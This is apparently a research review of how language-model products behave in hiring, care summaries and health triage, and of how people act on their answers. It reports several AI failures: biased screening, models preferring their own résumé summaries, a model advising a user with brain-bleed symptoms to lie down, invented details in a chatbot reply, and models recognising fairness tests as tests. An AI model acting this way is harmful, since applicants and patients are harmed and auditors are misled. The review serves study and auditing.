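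The rule can miss a bias that a paired test detects. If the model in the example shortlisted both applicants in 400 of the pairs, it selected 46% of A applicants and 43% of B applicants. That ratio of 0.93 passes easily, although the names almost certainly affected decisions. The rule can also raise a false alarm. An employer who selects three of ten women and four of ten men fails with a ratio of 0.75, but selecting one more woman would make the ratio 1. Real groups may also differ in qualifications, which a paired test holds constant.

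*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of data from the hiring software company pymetrics, therefore counts a difference as adverse impact only if it is both large and statistically significant. It also calculates the ratio separately for each position, because a company whose software serves many employers could have a good overall ratio even if one employer's applicants fared badly.

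### A reversal in the direction of bias

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan published an influential audit of three embedding models, which turn texts into vectors like those used in retrieval. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports that résumés with white-associated names did better than those with Black-associated names in 85% of the tests. This figure doesn't show how large the advantage was. Embedding models also don't make decisions in words, unlike the chat models that employers can now use.

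The direction of bias seems to have changed since. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 chat models on 24,024 pairs each, using about 6,000 real American job postings. The models saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to a telephone interview. For 13 of the models, the paper also compared men with women, in 48,048 pairs. The table shows which group had the advantage and by how many percentage points. Gaps in parentheses could be due to chance, given the number of models tested.

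| Model | Answered yes (race test) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | White 2.12 | Men 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (Black 0.35) | Women 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | Black 0.61 | Women 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | Black 3.01 | Women 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | Black 0.70 | Women 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | (Black 0.16) | Women 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | (Black 0.37) | (Women 0.03) |
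| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (Black 0.16) | Women 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | Black 1.04 | Women 2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | (Black 0.40) | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | Black 1.04 | Women 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (Black 0.14) | (Men 0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | Black 0.67 | (Women 0.18) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | Black 1.60 | Women 0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that clearly favoured white applicants and the only one that clearly favoured men. Its race gap is similar to human recruiters'. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 companies and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's gap is larger than the human one, but they compare it with a narrower estimate of 1.6 points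 from the same experiment.

The effect of a gap in percentage points also depends on how many applicants are accepted. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so its 2.12-point gap between white-named and Black-named applicants hardly affects the ratio of their acceptance rates, but it rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often. Of the 27 gaps in the table, only Claude 3 Haiku's gap between men and women would fail the four-fifths rule. It accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

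The audit tested a single model from 2023, so it can't show that models of that time generally favoured white men. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found a different pattern in an earlier GPT model. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80 out of 100, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to get a job than similar white men, white women would be 1.4 points more likely, and Black men would be 1.4 points less likely. An audit that compared Black and white applicants without separating men from women would miss most of these differences.

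GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different decisions in 2,803 pairs, or 12%, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the overall gap was small because the differences almost cancelled out. Its answer was yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is far larger than any of the gaps it measures.

### What might explain the reversal

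Gao and colleagues suggest that bias differs between models because of post-training, in which developers train a model further on selected examples and feedback. They propose that early models reproduced the bias in internet text, later training overcorrected it, and the newest models are moving towards neutrality. Their audit doesn't test this explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so its bias can't be attributed to raw text alone.

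Comparing the same model before and after post-training gives better evidence. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) made this comparison and found that group membership had small effects before post-training and much larger ones after it. The post-trained models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates. The study traces the difference partly to how unequally the training data represent these groups.

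*Monocultural Biases* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and found weaker effects of race and gender. On average, post-training made models 1.1% to 1.5% more likely to call back Black and female applicants, but the change varied between models. Only the shift against applicants over 40 was consistent. Post-training therefore probably explains part of the shift towards women and Black applicants, but developers who check only race and gender could miss a growing bias against older or disabled people.

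### How the question changes the result

The audit by Gao and colleagues used one short prompt. An employer's prompt would probably also describe the company and how selective it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added such details, including an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points. Every bias that emerged favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. An employer that tested a bare prompt and then added a page about company culture could therefore introduce a bias without noticing.

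The direction of bias can also depend on the decision. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay. Some models suggested paying women about 89 cents for every dollar paid to men. A company that used one model throughout hiring could favour women when shortlisting and men when setting salaries.

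*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a pay gap in the same direction. Five mostly older models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men. Part of this gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" on men's résumés and "empathetic" on women's. When both versions had the same adjectives, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models acting as a recruiter, but for only one of four acting as a senior expert.

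Newer models may be less sensitive to names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, using ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a clear difference. In hiring, Black applicants rated one at a time scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. This difference was in the same direction as most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found, but was too small to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models ranked the first candidate in a list slightly higher, and this effect was at least as large as any effect of race or gender.

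This audit also gives a reason to doubt simple paired tests. When the models compared several applications that differed only in the applicant's name, they ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked the applications equal when the only difference was a hobby, so the equal rankings may simply reflect the applicants' equal qualifications. The researchers avoided the problem by also varying the candidates' quality, balanced across groups, so that no single request looked like a test.

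### Preference for AI-written résumés

Many applicants now use a language model to improve their résumés, and a screener may respond to the style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written before such tools were widespread and had models write a new summary for each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After the researchers controlled for length, tone and other features of the writing, the five larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%.

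Each of these percentages is the difference between two probabilities. GPT-4o's score of 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and a human summary of equal quality about 9% of the time. A model without a preference would choose each half the time and score zero.

Measured features can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked people to judge a small sample. The models consistently chose their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the original. "Self-preference" may be an imprecise name, though, because GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than the reverse. Applicants may benefit from using any capable model, even if the employer uses a different one.

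The researchers then simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool contained ten résumés from five candidates, each of whom appeared once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model chose four of the ten. Résumés with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest effects in fields such as sales and accounting. Candidates in a real pool also differ in experience, so style would probably affect the result less. In the main experiment, the models saw only the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé or a job description.

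Two simple changes reduced the bias. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered GPT-4o's figure from 82% to 61% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote worked better, lowering the figure to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama-3.3-70B. The small models had little preference for their own text, but they may also be worse at recognising a good summary.

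### Can screeners identify the better candidate?

A program that shortlisted people by tossing a coin would show no bias in a large paired test, even though it ignored their qualifications. Webster calls this problem the "illusion of neutrality". In an audit of eight AI platforms, several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They began with a résumé that met a job's requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. A model could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The table shows how often five of the nine models picked the better candidate. The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

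| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

For most of the models, over 80% of the errors were failures to choose, which a recruiter could still correct. If a product forces the model to choose, the recruiter loses that chance. When candidates were equally qualified, most models still picked one in more than 10% of cases, sometimes for invented reasons such as better formatting. When forced to choose between equally qualified candidates, several models favoured women and Black candidates, while GPT-5 was close to even. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, the models chose the better candidate an average of 9 percentage points less often.

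In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested whether newer models were ready for use in a hiring system. They built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in the same way and asked four open models to assess them in six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores and comparisons. Scores out of 100 reflected missing qualifications best. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications. In the yes-or-no format, the model shortlisted the weaker résumé every time.

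In comparisons of two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one much more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. But Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for the first position, so a company can't assume that models always favor the second. It could run each comparison in both orders and send conflicting results to a recruiter.

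The audit also tested names, including Indian surnames associated with protected castes, and found no significant overall bias. Individual scores could still differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened résumé for an IT job 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Only Nadar is on the list of protected-caste surnames, but other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Such differences can cancel out in an average, but a lower score can still keep an applicant from getting an interview.

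### Care notes that played down women's needs

A model can also treat groups differently without ranking anyone. English councils use social workers' notes to decide what care older people need, and a summary that leaves out an illness could make someone's case look less urgent. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 real notes from a London council and made a male and a female version of each. Four models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, summarised both versions at several lengths.

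Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma used 5% more words about physical health for men than for women and 8% more about mental health. It used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". In another, the man's summary mentioned a "complex medical history", while the woman's began with her living alone in a town house.

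Invented diagnoses were rare, so the differences came mostly from what Gemma left out or described vaguely. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative, which could favor men because a council gives more care to people with greater needs. A tester relying on an automated measure of tone could easily have mistaken this for a bias against men.

Rickman didn't test whether social workers would have given the women less care after reading the summaries. The notes were also short, and both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about Google's or Meta's current models. But two models of similar size and age gave very different results on the same notes, so a supplier of such software should test the model it has chosen.

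### Group information in the system prompt

An integrator may tell the model something about its users, for example that a health app's users are mostly women. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters where this information appears. The study gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 50 descriptions of users, such as "a Christian" or "a socialist", sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in a message from the user.

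The models first described various groups of people to each user. The negativity of these descriptions varied more from user to user when the system prompt gave the user's identity than when the user gave it in a message. This was true of every model except GPT-4o-mini, which showed almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest difference. It wrote that centrists lack courage and conviction when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, but described centrists neutrally when the user gave the same identity in a message.

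The models also ranked four cases by priority in situations such as organ transplants and disaster relief. Only the identity of the person asking changed. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four transplant patients A, B, C, D when a user said they were Black. With that identity in the system prompt, it imitated a dialect and ranked them A, C, B, D. One of the six pairs of patients swapped places, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. In most models, rankings differed more from the ranking for an unidentified user when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in a message.

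However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That instruction could account for much of the slanted language. An integrator could separate the two effects by putting the same sentence in both places.

### From a model to a product

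None of these audits directly measures how often a hiring product harms applicants. A product's prompt may be longer than the test prompt, its software may remove names, and its scores may affect only the order in which a recruiter reads applications. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) distinguishes testing a hiring tool from measuring the outcomes of the whole hiring process. Recruiters may correct a bad recommendation or follow it.

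A cut-off can enlarge or hide a bias. Suppose a model gives one applicant 72 points and an identical applicant with a different name 70. An employer who interviews everyone above 60 would interview both, but one with a cut-off of 71 would interview only the first. Cut-offs also don't transfer between models. When Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions, they got 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer who switched models and kept the old cut-off could therefore change who gets through.

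Names are an imperfect signal too, because they can suggest income, education or citizenship as well as race, and a model may not infer the group the tester intended. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify each applicant's group from the whole profile. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time, but white applicants only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. The study therefore largely compared other applicants with people whose background the model did not identify, rather than with people it identified as white.

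Using a signal other than a name, such as dialect or an explicit statement of race, can reverse a result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several signals. The result from a single signal differed from the majority result on which group had the advantage in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority result isn't necessarily right, but a result based on names alone may not hold for applicants whose résumés reveal their background in other ways.

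Data from real products avoid some of these problems. Webster cites a study by Kassir and colleagues in which a commercial hiring platform assessed about 400,000 candidates. Black candidates were selected at 0.93 times the rate of white candidates, and women at 0.98 times the rate of men, both well above four-fifths. The researchers have ties to the company. The platform also builds a separate assessment model for each job, so the results don't show how a general chatbot would perform. Nor can the ratios show whether equally qualified people got the same result.

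An employer can get closer to an answer by running matched pairs through its own system, with the real prompt, job description and cut-off. It should also check that the test could detect a bias large enough to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by adding artificial biases of known size to their triage rankings. They reliably detected shifts of a quarter of a position or more, but not shifts of a tenth or less. If an employer's test misses a bias the employer planted, finding no bias in the system is weak evidence that it treats real applicants equally.

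## Experiments on how people act on wrong or biased answers

Paired tests show which candidates a model would shortlist, but only an experiment with people can reveal whether recruiters correct a biased recommendation or follow it. People can rely too much on a model's answers. They can also ignore a correct answer, misread it, or leave out a detail the model needed. A product can therefore fail its users even if its model does well when tested alone.

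### A trial of chatbots for health advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each. The 1,298 UK adults who took part imagined being the patient. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could fit each scenario, and participants got credit for naming at least one.

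The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which model they were using. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

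| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | Just under half | No significant difference from people using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot, which implies that the control group named one just under half the time. The control group was also better at naming the dangerous "red flag" conditions. The four groups did about equally well at judging the level of care needed. They were right 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four tended to underestimate the urgency.

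The chatbots therefore didn't improve the decision that matters most for safety, and their users were worse at identifying what might be wrong. But people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. A company that judged such a product by user satisfaction could easily conclude that the product was helping its users.

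The comparison with the models alone is less clear-cut than it looks in the first column. One matching condition was enough for credit and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models also did much worse at choosing the level of care than at naming conditions. Llama 3 alone chose correctly less than half the time, and its users did not do significantly worse than that.

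### Where the information was lost

Users left out some of the information when they described the symptoms to the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of these conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full text. In about half or more of the conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer still didn't include one.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that users named in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

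Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details a doctor would have asked for. Other users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards a narrow answer.

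The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Two others focused on a minor term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although all participants lived in the UK.

In one example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Both had mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the first had written that the headache came on suddenly. The second user had no way of knowing that this detail mattered, and the model could have asked about it.

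Some users recovered from errors. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user steered the conversation back and reached the right answer. Two other users seem to have trusted the chatbot because of its manner. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The participants received £2.25 each and had to describe pain they had only read about. A real patient would know where it hurts but might also be frightened or in a hurry, so real conversations could go better or worse. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. Newer models may reduce the first loss, because those that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested often made their advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. But the patient may still report it wrongly or ignore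 the advice.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

A developer would not have found these problems with the usual tests. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams about conditions from the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

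The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real users. Their choices were also too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The scenarios in which they had trouble naming a condition also differed from those that were hard for real users.

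Many tests of support agents, including the bank help desk in *τ-Knowledge*, also rely on simulated customers. Such tests can find faults in how an agent searches documents or updates an account. But if a simulated customer states every relevant fact in order, the test will not show what happens when a real customer forgets to mention a second card on the account. A newer model might imitate people better than GPT-4o did, but a developer would have to compare it with real users to find out.

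### Diagnosis without a patient at the keyboard

Medical AI appears to perform far better when no patient has to type the question. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported new results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

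In the test, described in the earlier paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a second language model called the Gatekeeper has the case file and releases facts when MAI-DxO or a doctor requests them. If MAI-DxO asks where the pain is, the Gatekeeper answers from the file. MAI-DxO's diagnosis then goes straight to scoring, so no patient has to choose between several suggestions or decide whether to believe them. The test therefore leaves out both steps at which the British participants lost information.

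MAI-DxO may still be better than a 2024 chatbot at getting information from patients, because it is built to ask for whatever is missing. Microsoft plans to test this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. The company gave no start date, according to EconoTimes. Even a good result would not show what patients do with a diagnosis.

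Researchers from the same hospital and Harvard Medical School published another study in April 2026 in which a model outperformed doctors at diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) opens with an example in which the AI scans a patient's medical records and suspects that lupus explains the worsening symptoms. The AI used information that clinicians had already recorded, which is very different from two sentences that a worried person types into a phone.

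In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes from the British trial and the test of ChatGPT Health that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. The trial alone doesn't justify such strong advice, because its control group chose the right level of care no more often than the chatbot users did. People who switched from a chatbot to a search engine would probably have made about as many wrong choices.

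### Biased recommendations in hiring

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing job candidates closely followed biased AI suggestions. They asked Americans recruited through a website for paid research participants to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 choices.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships in student or cultural associations signalled their race.

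Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had set but presented as coming from an AI. These recommendations were balanced in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in another, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how strongly three real embedding models had preferred white candidates. In the severely biased round, the supposed AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw bias that matched common stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the opposite.

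The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more white candidates than others.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

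Without advice, people's choices were fairly even. Moderately biased advice shifted them so far that they did not differ significantly from the AI's preferences. People departed significantly from the advice only when it was severely biased, and even then they mostly followed it. The direction of the bias made little difference.

The 90% figure is the share of choices in which most of the selected candidates were white, not the share of selected candidates who were white. The researchers excluded rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice contained either two white candidates and one from the other group or the reverse. At 90%, each white candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each equally qualified candidate from the other group has a 55% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold. Moderate bias in favour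 of white candidates for high-status jobs gives chances of about 88% and 63%, a ratio of 0.71, which is also below the threshold.

Participants had to leave out one of four equally qualified candidates and had little else to go on, so the AI's advice may have served as a tie-breaker. The experiment shows how a bias can pass through human review without anyone making a choice that looks unreasonable on its own. It doesn't show that people would follow an obviously bad recommendation, because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate.

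### Did people notice the bias?

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, rather than nearly always. The article suggests that people may recognise the bias but that their awareness isn't strong enough to cancel it. Another possible explanation is that some participants preferred another résumé or chose carelessly. Carelessness was not rare, since participants included the unqualified candidate among their three choices in about 15% of all rounds.

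A low opinion of the recommendations only partly protected people from their influence. Among people who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias against white candidates still lowered the probability of choosing mostly white candidates for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. People who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 points when severe bias matched stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted stereotypes. These results are weaker evidence than the main result because the analysis was exploratory and participants gave their ratings after making their choices.

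The researchers also tried an implicit association test, similar to those in some workplace bias training. Participants sorted words and pictures linked to race and social status while the program timed their reactions. Taking this test before choosing candidates was associated with a shift of about 13% away from stereotypes, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that such training could reduce the spread of AI bias. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant and the effect concerned the status of the job, not how closely people followed the AI.

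Paid participants also differ from recruiters because they would never meet the person they chose or have to justify the choice to a manager. An experienced recruiter might resist the advice better, or might rely on it more after seeing it work well for months. The résumés came from ChatGPT, partly because real hiring data are almost impossible to get, as senior author Aylin Caliskan told the University of Washington.

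### Recruiters who believed they were in control

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI at work. The recruiters used it to define the qualifications for a job, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. They still believed that they kept the final say, and often said that the AI made no decisions or did only low-level tasks. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, a recruiter who relies on it still makes the final choice, but without knowing about that answer.

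The hiring experiment could not detect this kind of influence, because every participant received the complete résumés and the same job description. In a real company, the AI may have affected both before the recruiter sees any recommendations. If an unnecessary degree requirement had already put off half the potential applicants, asking the recruiter to approve the final shortlist would not undo that.

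Many recruiters also felt they had little choice about using the tools, because their managers wanted them to and applicants were using AI too. The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing skills, which would make errors harder to spot.

The interviews can't show how many hiring decisions would have been different without AI. The researchers interviewed 22 people: 19 of the 560 they approached through LinkedIn, and three they found through acquaintances and referrals. Those who agreed may not be typical, and they described their work from memory. But the study shows where employers should look for AI influence that recruiters don't count as a decision.

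### Warnings, source links and explanations

Integrators often try to prevent over-reliance by adding a warning, a link to the source or an explanation of the answer. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. One study found explanations more valuable when the task was difficult, and another found that people over-relied less on AI when the task was easy.

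A likely reason is the effort of checking. If a support chat quotes the sentence from the returns policy that covers faulty goods, the customer can compare it with the answer in seconds. A paragraph of fluent reasoning takes longer to check and may make a wrong answer more convincing. A confidence score helps only if answers marked "90% sure" are right about nine times in ten, which the user can't verify from one answer.

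Source links help people catch a wrong answer only if they have a reason to doubt it and open the links. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct rule, but Jake Moffatt relied on the chatbot's wrong reply.

To find out whether a warning helps, a company has to measure how often users act on right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a product gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users act on 90% of both kinds, or 90 wrong answers and 810 right ones. After the company adds a warning, users act on only 60% of both kinds, or 60 wrong answers and 540 right ones. The warning has prevented 30 mistakes, but users also disregard 270 more right answers, and they are no better at telling the two apart. If the right answers told them to see a doctor, the warning could do more harm than good. A source link would be far more useful if it reduced the number of wrong answers users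 acted on to 60 but kept the number of right ones near 810.

### Relying on a human reviewer

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the model's errors, as Ontario does with doctors who use AI scribes. Human review is also common in hiring. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the hiring experiment, argues that policies requiring a human in the loop do not go far enough, because people can't adequately identify and correct the bias that enters their decisions.

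Their experiment supports this for subtle bias between similar candidates. It is weaker evidence for reviewers who have a clear standard to check against, such as a doctor who remembers prescribing a different drug. Expertise doesn't solve the problem, though, because professionals can fail to benefit from good advice as well as follow bad advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who were using it.

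Seeing a model's answer can influence a reviewer's judgement, but people commonly assume that the reviewer judges independently. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer working without AI would judge 90% of such cases correctly. The company might expect the reviewer to catch 90 of the errors. But if the reviewer sees the model's answer first and accepts it in 90% of those cases, they catch only ten. These figures are invented, but a company can measure its own by mixing known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer corrects. It should also count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

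Planted errors won't reveal a bias that is visible only across many decisions. To detect one, the employer has to compare selection rates between groups, both in the model's recommendations and in the recruiters' final choices. If the two sets of rates are nearly the same, the recruiters are probably not correcting much.

The employer could also have recruiters record their own choice before they see the model's. In the hiring experiment, people without advice chose fairly evenly, but the researchers did not test whether choosing first would help people resist biased advice on the same candidates. This step would also take more time, since recruiters would have to read every résumé themselves.

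## Studies of source code and of the people who build these products

Human reviewers miss many of a model's errors, so builders have good reason to prevent them. Some of these errors start in the software around the model, which may send a vague prompt, supply the wrong document or parse the reply incorrectly. Researchers have found such integration defects in most of the products whose code they examined.

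### One hundred open-source applications

Shao and colleagues carried out the first large study of these defects. They chose 100 applications from GitHub, in the versions available on May 22, 2024. Each combined a language model with retrieval and served a practical purpose, most often answering questions about documents. The researchers went through more than 3,000 issue reports, in which users and developers describe problems, and confirmed 320 defects. They then searched all 100 applications for the same kinds of defect and found 226 more. The 546 defects fell into 18 patterns, and 77 of the applications had more than three kinds of defect.

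The researchers counted a problem only if a change in how the parts worked together could reduce it. They left out errors that only a better model could prevent, so the study can't show what share of all wrong answers comes from the software.

DB-GPT, an application that turns plain-language requests into database queries, shows roughly how far better software could reduce errors. On 1,534 test requests, 24% of its queries had syntax errors, and for these the user saw only a message that began "Application error". Simple rules, or a second attempt in which the model was given the error message, could have fixed 26.9% of the faulty queries, which would have lowered the error rate to about 17.5%.

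### Four common defects

In 77 of the applications, the prompt gave the model too little information or unclear instructions. ChatIQ, a chatbot for the workplace messaging service Slack, answers questions from past messages and uploaded files. A user uploaded an email inviting people to discuss a work plan and later asked about the discussion. ChatIQ found the right email and gave it to the model, but the reply added an annual gathering and a training plan for new employees to the agenda, neither of which the email mentioned. The agenda was plausible, so the user could have prepared for topics that nobody had planned to discuss. Shao and colleagues suggest adding an instruction such as "Please precisely answer according to the given file." They expect this to reduce invented details but don't measure by how much, so a builder would need to test it.

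In 45 applications, the search supplied the wrong text, a problem that better instructions don't help much with. babyAGI, a program that turns goals into task lists, searched its database for the user's whole goal, such as preparing a farewell. This was too vague to match the relevant entries, so the user got a plan that didn't use them. babyAGI could already divide the goal into steps such as inviting guests and ordering food, and a separate search for each step would have found the entries. ChatDocs instead retrieved irrelevant text when a search about climate change returned recipes. It could have checked each result's relevance before adding it to the prompt.

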